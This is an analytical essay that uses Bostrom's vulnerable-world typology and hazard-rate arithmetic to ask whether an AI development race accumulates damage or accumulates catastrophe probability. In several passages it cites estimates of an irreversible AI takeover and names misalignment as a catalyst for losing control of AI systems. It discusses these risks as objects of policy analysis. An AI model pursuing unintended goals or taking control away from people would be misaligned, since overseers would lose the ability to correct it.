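# Accumulated Catastrophe Probability and Accumulated Damage in AI Development Races

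## Bostrom's four kinds of civilizational vulnerability

Each greenhouse gas emitter warms the planet a little, and the damage accumulates. When companies race to build the most capable AI systems, the probability of a catastrophe may accumulate instead, because a company that cuts safety testing to stay ahead may harm nobody in most cases but still make one catastrophic event more likely. Whether damage or probability accumulates in an AI race affects what the companies have reason to do, what evidence could warn them in time, and what a regulator would have to limit.

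In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability that could let a new technology bring down the civilization that invents it. His classification rests on a broader argument about invention.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to a hand pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has pulled out many balls, most of them white and none so far black, and he credits this to luck rather than careful technology policy. Nobody can put a ball back. He admits that the metaphor is crude, because one discovery leads to others, inventors sometimes get a hint of a ball's color beforehand, and many people reach into the urn at once.

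The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point reach a set of capabilities that makes its devastation extremely likely, unless it has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition".

That condition is roughly the present world order, and it has three features. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly condemns. The capacity for global governance is also limited, because states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves, especially where vital security interests are at stake. Finally, actors' motives vary widely. Many pursue money,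 power, status or convenience, while a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the lack of an authority above states. Bostrom's "semi-anarchic" condition also includes states' limited ability to prevent crimes by individuals. Even a well-run state fails to prevent every murder, which a society can survive as long as one murderer can kill only a few people. A technology that greatly increased the harm one person can do would remove that limit.

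"Devastation" means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. The death threshold is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know whether the default outcome would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, such as near-total surveillance or a strong global authority, and a catastrophe well short of extinction could be.

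Bostrom does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, only that nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) proposes a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its extinction near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He sees a continuum of positions between the two. He also notes that a recipe for ruin depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a given molecule can start a pandemic depends on which antibodies existing immune systems can make. The same caution applies to Bostrom's four types, since each describes a technology together with the people who hold it and the incentives they face. Under different assumptions, nuclear weapons are examples of three of the types.

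### Who acts, why, and how much one act can do

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes civilizational devastation extremely likely. The standard example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass was enough to cause a nuclear explosion. Secrecy would have failed because other physicists would have had the same idea, and no government could have eliminated glass, metal and batteries.

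Only a tiny minority would use such a bomb, whether out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for revenge or extortion. Each would ruin only a city, but enough of them could ruin a civilization without coordinating. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterred by any penalty, which is over 8,000 people at today's population.

The easier a technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be to count as a vulnerability here, and vice versa. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape destruction, and the technology might not count as a civilizational vulnerability. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, it would count, because one success anywhere would be enough.

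Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only perhaps 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether a new technology would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing attackers changes that number by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over three orders of magnitude, the risk falls by about 10 percent, and if it is spread over six, by about 5 percent.

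A Type-2a vulnerability exists when technology gives powerful actors the ability to devastate civilization and the semi-anarchic default condition gives them incentives to use it. The example, "safe first strike", is a counterfactual Cold War. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, thanks in good part to missile submarines that an attacker could not expect to find, so neither could hope to gain by striking first. This would have been different if submarines had been easy to track, nuclear explosions had destroyed other warheads over a much wider radius, and nobody could have detected a launch in time to answer it. The side that struck first would then have come through relatively unscathed, or might have believed so, while the other side would have been destroyed. Two governments that both preferred peace could have gone to war, each for fear that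 the other would strike first. The actors in this example are a handful of states motivated by self-preservation, and a decision by any one of them would be enough to cause the devastation.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors face incentives to take some slightly damaging action, and the combined effect is civilizational devastation. It requires no powerful actor. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". The projections he cites put warming by 2100 at 3 to 4.5°C without significant emissions cuts. He imagines a climate several times more sensitive, with a rise of 15 or 20°C, in a world where fossil fuels are cheaper, clean energy is more expensive and no geoengineering is workable. Drivers and loggers in that world want money and convenience, and none of them wants the outcome or could cause it alone.

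The temptation need not be large. Suppose a private action saves each person who takes it a fraction X of annual income, but devastates civilization once half the world's population has taken it. Bostrom thinks a saving of less than 1 percent might tempt that half. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 percent to tempt half of them, this would avert disaster only if the saving were between 1 and 2 percent.

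In both Type-2a and Type-2b, the destructive choice appeals to people with ordinary motives. If only one in a million actors able to launch a first strike would do it, a world with a handful of such actors would have little to fear. The same rate would be disastrous in the easy nukes scenario, because so many people could build a bomb.

A Type-0 vulnerability requires neither bad motives nor bad incentives. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the atomic bomb, wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it could not. The first test, in 1945, confirmed this. But physicists miscalculated the yield of Castle Bravo, a 1954 test. They predicted 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of the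 bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. If an equally easy mistake had hidden a real danger of igniting the atmosphere in 1945, the first test would have ended all life on Earth.

Bostrom calls this counterfactual "Castle Bravissimo" and considers it an imperfect example. If the physicists had found a 1 percent chance of ignition and needed another ten years to settle the matter, they would have wanted to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would not wait. (According to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, the possibility of a runaway reaction may have cooled Hitler's interest in a bomb.) This scenario counts as a Type-2a vulnerability with probabilistic harm, because strategic pressure pushes the key actors into the gamble even though none of them seeks destruction. In an endnote, Bostrom puts a race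 to develop superintelligence in the same category.

Bostrom defines a Type-0 vulnerability as a technology with a hidden risk such that the default outcome of its discovery is inadvertent devastation. To keep this type separate from the others, he stipulates that "inadvertent" means bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate. The key actors would go ahead even if they were adequately coordinated, because they would mistakenly believe that the benefits outweighed the costs. His cleaner example is "surprising strangelets", in which a high-energy physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists who analyzed this possibility judged its probability negligible, but their analysis could contain a hidden flaw, as the one for Castle Bravo did. The actors in this example are responsible scientists who have given the technology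 an ordinary amount of scrutiny, and a single experiment does all the harm.

### What an AI race is

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an "AI race" as a situation in which nations and corporations feel that they must build and deploy AI rapidly to secure their positions and survive. By this description, a race can start even if their belief about the prize is wrong.

The race has few participants. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, refers to the "four biggest" frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. States, chiefly the United States and China, stand behind the labs. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace how a narrative of a race between the two countries took hold in Washington. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended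 a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall and his coauthors judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, the stage far beyond AGI.

Some writers think that the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the world. AI systems can help with AI research, so each generation could speed up the making of the next, and a small lead might grow into a decisive one. Rendall and colleagues also report doubts. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Rendall and colleagues object to racing whether or not the winner would dominate, because the rival could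 win, the race could start a war, or humans could lose control of the systems they had built.

The gap between the United States and China is small enough for the race to continue. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would trail by 13 to 14 months if they could not closely follow American work.

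Safety work uses the same resources as the race. Testing a model takes weeks, during which a rival can move ahead, and chips running safety experiments are not training the next model. A lab's safety margin is the testing, safeguards and delay it keeps beyond what it thinks strictly necessary, and under competition that margin is an obvious thing to cut. Nielsen argues more generally that many aspects of safety are approximately public goods, which markets undersupply. Labs do sometimes accept delays for safety. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the first large stage of training, for its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns.

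In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. Berkowitz reported that two months later, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, even if it meant less growth. How much the leader would lose by slowing down is disputed. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down and probably keep its lead, partly because Chinese labs learn from new American models and would have fewer to learn from if American labs withheld them.

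## How damage adds up and how probability adds up

When several companies each trim their safety margins, the damages they cause add up, like tons of carbon dioxide. Probabilities of catastrophe combine by a different rule, so summing them gives the wrong total.

A worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, provides numbers for both. Three companies take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With regulation, the chance might fall to around 40 percent, or roughly 1 percent per company per month. The AI Futures Project is highly uncertain about these numbers and gives them only for illustration. Rounded off, the example is three labs working for 18 months, or 54 lab-months,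 with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in each lab-month.

### The two totals

Accumulated damage is harm that grows as the sum of many contributions, each of which does some actual harm. If contribution number i does damage dᵢ, the total is

D = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

The order of the contributions doesn't matter, and each counts in full regardless of the others. This is a simplification for the climate, because the harm from one more ton of emissions depends on how warm the planet already is, but every ton does warm it. Engineers add up metal fatigue in the same way. Under Miner's Rule, which NIST, the American standards institute, describes in its engineering handbook, the damage to a part after n cycles of stress is proportional to n/N, where N is the number of cycles the part can survive at that stress. A part that can survive 10,000 cycles has used up a quarter of its life after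 2,500.

Accumulated probability is the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once. It grows with each risky act, even if no act so far has done harm. A draw is an occasion on which the catastrophe could happen. In the example, each lab-month is one draw.

The easiest way to find the total is to work out the chance that nothing goes wrong. If the first draw has a probability p₁ of catastrophe, the world survives it with probability 1 − p₁. Of the worlds that survive the first draw, a fraction 1 − p₂ survive the second, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance of surviving every draw, and the rest is the probability of catastrophe:

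P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 54 draws at 1 percent each, the chance of surviving them all is 0.99 multiplied by itself 54 times, which is 0.58. The probability of catastrophe is therefore about 42 percent, while simple addition gives 54 percent. (The multiplication assumes that one draw's outcome has no bearing on another's, which would be false if the labs' systems shared a flaw.)

Adding the probabilities of each draw overstates the chance of catastrophe because it counts some worlds more than once. Two draws at 1 percent each add up to 2 percent, but the true figure is 1.99 percent, because the sum counts twice the one world in 10,000 where both draws would have ended in catastrophe. Over 54 draws, this overlap grows to 12 percentage points. The sum of 0.54 is the average number of catastrophes in a world that could suffer several. An insurer who covers house fires needs that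 number, because a fire in one house does not stop the next house from burning. If the first catastrophe ends the race, however, a second cannot happen.

Missile engineers worked out the product rule during the Second World War. According to NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship engineering command, the German V-1 team based an early reliability model on Eric Pieruschka's observation that the survival chances of identical elements multiply. The rule is sometimes called Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, another reliability pioneer. If a missile has 54 parts that must all work, and each is 99 percent reliable, the missile works 58 percent of the time.

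### Why hazards can be added

Probabilities do not add, but a closely related quantity does. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose it is 0.01 a month. Split a month into k equal slices, each with a chance of 0.01/k. The chance of surviving the whole month is (1 − 0.01/k) multiplied by itself k times, and as the slices get thinner this approaches e^(−0.01). The next month contributes another factor of the same kind, and multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents. If H is the cumulative hazard, meaning the hazard rate added up over time, the chance of survival is e^(−H) and the probability of catastrophe is

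P = 1 − e^(−H)

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this to AI. His example is a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, which gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. That is the risk from one lab over one year. Three labs over 18 months have a cumulative hazard of 0.54, which gives about 42 percent. So 0.54 is wrong as a probability but right as a cumulative hazard. (A hazard rate of 0.01 a month is very slightly less than a 1 percent chance each month, but the difference changes the final figure by only 0.2 percentage points.)

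The formula also converts a probability back into a cumulative hazard. A 40 percent probability corresponds to 0.51, or just under 0.01 for each of 54 lab-months, in line with the AI Futures Project's figure.

Hazards add across labs as well as across months. An exercise in Auburn University's *INSY 7380 Reference* asks students to prove this for a system that fails as soon as any one of its units fails. If each unit has a constant failure rate, the system's failure rate is the sum of the units' rates, and the average time to failure is one divided by that sum. Three labs with a hazard of 0.01 a month each have a combined hazard of 0.03 a month, so the average wait for a catastrophe would be about 33 months if nothing changed. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' technical letter *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001) also adds the units' rates, whatever the distribution of failures, so the rates need not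 be constant.

NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"* sets out two conditions. The units must fail independently, and the first failure must bring down the whole system. The second condition fits an AI catastrophe that no lab would escape. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes this condition in a model of competing labs. The model adds all the labs' hazards into one industry total, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what every lab stood to gain.

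A hazard is a rate, so it can be converted between units of time, just as a speed can. The AI Futures Project notes that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per aircraft flight-hour. A hazard of 0.01 a month is about 14 in a million per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit.

Unlike a probability, a hazard rate can also be greater than 1. In one of Gan's scenarios, a full-speed race lasts 18 months, and its total hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 a month in the final month. If the final rate lasted for a month, the probability of catastrophe in that month would be about 70 percent. Three quarters of the scenario's cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. The example with a constant 1 percent a month is therefore much simpler than a real race might be, because a month near the end could carry far more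 risk than one near the beginning.

Cumulative hazard can be used to calculate the effect of a delay. In Gan's scenario, the full-speed race has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, or a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Suppose the labs stop advancing for a year at the start and continue their safety research. The extra year of risk from their existing models adds 0.02, but what they learn makes all later development safer and cuts the hazard of the remaining race from 1.39 to 0.49. The new total is 0.51, or a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the 40 percent in the AI Futures Project's example, so the calculation is not evidence that a year's pause would help this much.

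### How far this saves the climate comparison

When risk is measured as cumulative hazard, it can be divided among labs much as emissions can be divided among countries. Each lab in the example contributes 0.18 to the total of 0.54. If any lab cuts its contribution by 0.05, the total falls by 0.05, regardless of which lab cuts first. A regulator could in principle set a hazard budget for the industry and divide it among the labs.

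This does not work with percentage points. If one of the three labs closes before the period starts, the probability of catastrophe falls by 11.5 points, from 41.7 to 30.2 percent. Closing a second lab lowers it by another 13.8 points, and closing the last removes the remaining 16.5. The labs are identical, but the effect of closing each one depends on how many are still running. Gan therefore measures the benefit of a month's delay in cumulative hazard rather than percentage points.

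Cumulative hazard is still unlike carbon dioxide in at least two ways. First, it is much harder to measure. Scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air, but a hazard rate for a catastrophe that has never happened is a matter of judgment. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent is one such judgment, and Gan reports much lower ones. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 percent. These forecasts do not all cover the same event or period, so the gaps between the numbers overstate how much they disagree.

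The second difference is that hazard does not persist if no catastrophe occurs. Carbon dioxide emitted this year will warm the planet for a long time. If the labs get through 18 months without a catastrophe, the cumulative hazard of 0.54 has done no harm, and the chance of catastrophe in the next month depends only on that month's hazard. A dangerous model still in use would continue to add hazard, but that hazard would belong to the later months. A carbon budget limits a stock that is physically present in the atmosphere, whereas a budget for cumulative hazard would limit how much risk people agree to take over a period.

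### A world in which the labs do damage

In a second hypothetical world with the same three labs and the same 18 months, each lab-month is certain to destroy 1 percent of what a catastrophe would destroy. After 54 lab-months, the labs have destroyed 54 percent of it.

**The spread of outcomes.** In the damage world, the loss is the same every time, and it would be nearly the same even if the damage varied from month to month. Suppose each lab-month destroyed between 0 and 2 percent, at random and independently of the others. The high and low months would mostly cancel out, and the total would fall between about 46 and 62 percent in 19 cases out of 20. In the world with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per lab-month, the labs destroy nothing in 58 percent of cases and everything in the other 42 percent, so the expected loss of 42 percent is far from either possible outcome.

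When damage accumulates, independence between the draws narrows the range of total damage because many separate losses average out. When the probability of a catastrophe accumulates, there is only one possible loss, so there is nothing to average. An insurer can cover thousands of houses because they will not all burn at once, but there is only one civilization, so the risk of an AI catastrophe cannot be pooled in this way.

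A probability can't go above 1. In the example, the first lab-month adds one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe and the 54th adds only 0.59 of a point, because by then there is already a 41 percent chance that the catastrophe has happened. In the damage world, the 54th lab-month does as much harm as the first.

| Lab-months | Total damage, as a share of one catastrophe | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
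|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 12 | 12% | 0.12 | 11.3% |
| 18 | 18% | 0.18 | 16.5% |
| 54 | 54% | 0.54 | 41.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 1.00 | 63.2% |
| 200 | 200% | 2.00 | 86.5% |

After 200 lab-months, the labs in the damage world would have done as much harm as two catastrophes, if there were that much to destroy. The probability approaches 1 but never reaches it. For small totals, the last column is almost the same as the second, which is why people can often add small probabilities and get approximately the right answer. The difference matters when the total risk is large, and it also affects how much a lab gains by being careful when its rivals are not.

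A constant risk eventually brings the probability of catastrophe close to 1. Three labs with a combined hazard of 0.03 a month for ten years would have a cumulative hazard of 3.6 and a 97 percent chance of catastrophe. If the combined hazard instead halved every year, the total would never exceed 0.72, however long the labs continued, and the probability would never exceed about 51 percent. The philosopher Toby Ord has called humanity's present level of risk unsustainable. In *Risky Business*, a report on a seminar at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), he said that "either we destroy ourselves or we build institutions to manage it." The arithmetic supports him to the extent that a society must keep lowering its hazard rate to have a good chance of lasting.

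**Repair and compensation.** After six months in the damage world, the labs have destroyed 18 percent of what a catastrophe would destroy. People can see the damage and start to repair it. They can also stop the labs before the other 36 percent is destroyed. The courts and the labs' assets still exist, at least in part, so people can tax the labs or sue them.

In the other world, there is an 83 percent chance that nothing has happened after six months, in which case nobody has a loss to be compensated for. If the catastrophe has happened, compensation may be impossible, because the people who would pay or receive it may be dead or may no longer control anything. How much can be repaired depends on the catastrophe. Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation includes disasters that most people would survive, and some repair could be possible after those. The AI Futures Project has in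 mind a takeover that humans could not reverse, and it argues that regulators must assess risk in advance because evaluating it afterward does not work when one failure is irreversible and unacceptable.

The damage world is still worse in at least one respect, because its labs are certain to do great harm, while the labs in the other world will more likely than not do none.

### Whether equal expected losses are equally bad

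So far, the damage world loses 54 percent, while the other loses an average of 42 percent. The expected losses become equal if each lab-month in the damage world destroys 1 percent of what is left instead of 1 percent of the original amount. After 54 lab-months, 58 percent then remains for certain in the damage world, while in the other world there is a 58 percent chance that everything remains.

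Suppose that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that each lab-month in the damage world kills a random 1 percent of the people still alive. Each person then has a 42 percent chance of being killed in either world, so someone who cared only about their own survival would have no reason to prefer one world to the other.

The expected number of deaths is the same in both worlds, so which is worse depends on what one most wants to avoid. In the damage world, 42 percent of humanity dies, and the survivors remember it and can rebuild. In the other world, there is a 42 percent chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. By Bostrom's standard, the damage world is worse, because it is certain to pass his devastation threshold of 15 percent of the population, which it does after 17 lab-months, in the sixth month. The other world has only a 42 percent chance of devastation. For someone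 who most wants to avoid human extinction, the other world is far worse, because the damage world has no chance of extinction in this period.

A strict expected-value reasoner would say that it does settle the question. On this view, one should multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. The spread of outcomes doesn't matter in itself.

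There is a serious argument for this view. Suppose people dislike the all-or-nothing gamble so much that they would accept the certain death of 47 percent of the population to avoid a 42 percent chance that everyone dies. This would raise each person's chance of being killed from 42 to 47 percent, which is hard to justify to them. An expected-value reasoner would also say that the extinction example is misleading because it leaves out the people who might have lived later and everything they might have done. Extinction would prevent all those lives, but humanity would probably recover from the partial disaster and most of them would still happen. If the future counts, the loss from extinction is much more than 1/0.42 times as large as the loss from the partial disaster, so the expected losses were never equal. On this view, the two worlds do differ in value, and a proper expected-value calculation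 already reflects the difference.

Much of the disagreement goes away once both sides agree on what to count. A person who objects to the gamble because of future generations can make the same objection in expected-value terms. But even when the loss includes everything that matters, a person might still prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same expected value, or the reverse, because the world runs only once and the average never happens. An expected-value reasoner can reply that people face many separate risks over time, and that following expected value in all of them gives the best result on average. This reply is weaker for extinction, because there are no later gambles to make up for the loss.

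*Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk studies, objects to the method itself. It lists expected-value approaches to decisions under uncertainty among methods that it says are hard to justify and push the field away from best practice in disaster risk reduction and climate science. The objection is strongest when nobody knows the probabilities. The probability of catastrophe over 54 lab-months would be about 5 percent if the true chance per lab-month were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, and about 94 percent if it were 5 percent. An expected-value calculation turns this range into one number, which can look much more reliable than the guesses behind it. Defenders of expected-value reasoning can answer that people have to decide anyway, and that their decisions depend on a probability whether or not they write it down.

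Each lab in Gan's model of competition considers only its own expected value. It multiplies what it stands to gain by the chance of survival, e^(−H), and discounts for delay. It would therefore be indifferent between a certain loss of 42 percent of its stake and a 42 percent chance of losing all of it. Because this calculation leaves out everyone else's deaths and losses, even someone who accepts expected-value reasoning would not accept the lab's version as a guide for society.

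To judge whether a safety policy is worthwhile for society, a regulator using strict expected-value reasoning would have to decide how much AI service is worth giving up for each percentage point of catastrophe risk removed. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines a policy under which labs spend a year on safety research before they continue development. In his scenario, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. He does not convert either figure into the other.

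## Whether an AI race fits Type-1, Type-2a or Type-2b

The three labs in the worked example either cause a catastrophe or do no harm, and the chance of a catastrophe grows with every month of work. Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" pathogen scenario, which he classes as Type-1, follows the same pattern. Many of its five-person teams might fail without hurting anyone, but one success would cause a catastrophe.

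The resemblance suggests an argument for putting an AI race in Type-1. One failure at one lab could cause a catastrophe, without small harms having to accumulate as they do with greenhouse gases. A race creates many occasions for such a failure. An AI race would then be a series of Type-1 draws, with labs in place of the teams of five.

### Testing the premises

Whether one failure could be enough depends on the circumstances. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes a "state of vulnerability" from the catalyst that turns it into a loss of control over AI. The catalyst can be misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or a malfunction. Outside a state of vulnerability, a malfunction is an ordinary accident that engineers can fix. The premise that one failure could be enough is therefore false for weak systems with little access to anything important,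 but it becomes more plausible as labs build stronger systems and people rely on them more.

An AI race creates many occasions for failure, but they arise differently than in bio-doom. Bostrom notes that if several actors each have some independent probability of taking an action, the probability that at least one of them takes it approaches 1 as their number grows. Bio-doom involves many attempts because there are many potential teams. An AI race has only a few participants, so most of its occasions for failure come from the same labs training one model after another and running each for months.

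This difference affects how the risk changes over time. A team that fails to make a pathogen will try to do better next year, which makes its next attempt more dangerous. An AI lab wants nothing to go wrong. If it learns from each model how to make the next one safer, the chance of catastrophe per model could fall, although the models' growing power tends to raise it.

An AI catastrophe need not be a sum of small harms, but this is not a reason to classify an AI race as Type-1 in particular, because Bostrom's main example of a Type-1 vulnerability is also a sum of harms.

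### Both kinds of accumulation within one type

In "easy nukes", damage accumulates because each bomb ruins only one city, so it takes many attackers to devastate civilization. If each bomb killed a million people, it would take more than 1,200 to reach Bostrom's devastation threshold of 15 percent of humanity, though fewer might be enough to wreck the world economy. Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city.

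In bio-doom, the probability of catastrophe accumulates. If five teams a year try to make the pathogen, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent in the first year and 79 percent over three years. These numbers are illustrative, but they are consistent with Bostrom's judgment that civilization would probably fall within a few years. He puts both scenarios in Type-1 because the apocalyptic residual is responsible in both.

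The Cold War is an example of accumulated probability among governments with ordinary motives, because each crisis carried some chance of nuclear war, however small. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than 50 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy thought in hindsight that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, hold that the probability was always very low.

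Even the climate example can be less clear-cut than it looks. Bostrom mentions a version of "worse global warming" in which greenhouse gases build up for a long time without much observable harm, and then temperatures shoot up. The early emissions would do little damage at the time, but they would still add to a physical total because the gas would remain in the air.

| Bostrom's scenario | Type | Who acts | What accumulates |
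|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Type-1 | Hundreds of people with destructive motives | Damage, city by city |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | Type-1 | Small teams with destructive motives | Probability, attempt by attempt |
| Safe first strike | Type-2a | Two governments that fear each other | Probability, crisis by crisis |
| Worse global warming | Type-2b | Billions of people with ordinary motives | Damage, ton by ton |
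| Surprising strangelets | Type-0 | Responsible scientists | Probability, experiment by experiment |

The types differ mainly in who acts and why, so we can't tell which type an AI race is from the accumulation of catastrophe probability alone.

### What the labs want

Type-1 vulnerabilities depend on a technology being easy to use and on actors wanting to cause destruction. Neither condition holds for frontier labs, which are few and well funded, and which would lose whatever they hoped to gain if a catastrophe occurred. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly distinguishes malicious use, in which people intend harm, from the AI race, in which competition pushes people into deploying unsafe systems.

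The remedies differ as well. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, and he proposes deradicalization to shrink it. (Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death.) Deradicalization might work on would-be terrorists, but it would do little about an AI race, because the people running the labs do not want anyone to die.

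Bostrom leaves room for stretching Type-1 to cover people like them. In an endnote, he writes that Type-0, in which a technology has a hidden danger, could be viewed as the limiting case of Type-1 because it requires no ill-intentioned actors. On this view, the two types form a scale of how many people have to want destruction, from hundreds in easy nukes to one team in bio-doom to nobody in the strangelet scenario. A lab that destroyed civilization by accident would belong at the same end of the scale as the physicists in the strangelet scenario.

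But this would make the race Type-0, where the cause must be bad luck and the actors would have gone ahead even with adequate coordination. There are signs that frontier labs would slow down if they were coordinated. More than a thousand of their employees have asked for the tools to carry out a deliberate slowdown, and the four biggest labs have endorsed slower development. Endorsing a slowdown commits the labs to little, so it is weak evidence of what they would do under a binding agreement. If they would go more slowly together than they do alone, part of the risk comes from competition rather than bad luck.

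Coordination among the labs might not be enough, either. Bostrom notes that even the strangelet scenario could involve a coordination problem, because the people who allocate science funding may have different priorities from the public that pays for it. Similarly, a cartel of labs could agree on a speed that suited all its members but imposed a risk that everyone else would refuse. Even without a race, such a catastrophe would result from a conflict between the labs' interests and everyone else's, and not just from bad luck.

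An AI race could still lead to a Type-1 vulnerability by making other dangerous technologies easier to build. In a talk on artificial superintelligence, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power it will confer and the lower barriers to making such technologies, not whether a rogue system gets out of control. If a widely available model could guide any small group through making a pathogen, the world would be close to the bio-doom scenario. The labs would have supplied the model, but the people who used it to make a pathogen would belong to the apocalyptic residual.

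### Bostrom's own answer

Bostrom bases his classification of an AI race on the variant of "Castle Bravissimo" in which physicists find a 1 percent chance that the bomb will ignite the atmosphere and need ten more years to settle the question. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted to wait (with the endnote "if 10 years, why not permanently"), but they might have tested the bomb anyway to make a Nazi nuclear monopoly less likely.

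A made-up example shows how people who want to survive could accept this gamble. Suppose the leaders believed that a ten-year delay would give Germany a 20 percent chance of a nuclear monopoly, and that such a monopoly would be a tenth as bad as the end of all life. The expected harm from waiting would be 2 percent of the worst outcome, compared with 1 percent from testing. If they also expected Germany to test a bomb of its own, waiting would not remove the risk of ignition.

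Bostrom classes this variant as Type-2a with probabilistic harm in the form of a risk externality, the part of a risk that falls on people other than the one who takes it. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have risked the lives of everyone on Earth, almost none of whom knew about the project.

In an endnote, Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence in the same category because, in unfavorable circumstances, a leading developer might have to choose between launching its own AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to a developer willing to take greater risks. A leader far enough ahead to finish its safety work without losing the lead would not face this choice, so the label would fit its situation less well.

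Type-2a requires an incentive to use the ability to devastate civilization. A lab's incentive is instead to launch a product, which may or may not cause devastation as an unwanted side effect. Bostrom allows for such cases by letting the harm be probabilistic, though this stretches his definition. The rest of the definition fits an AI race without stretching. He expects the powerful actors in Type-2a to be mostly states, perhaps alongside "a few especially powerful non-state actors", which could include frontier labs. The motive need not be fear of a rival, since he also considers a world in which a nuclear attack brings great economic gains. A lab that races for revenue would therefore qualify as well as one that races out of fear.

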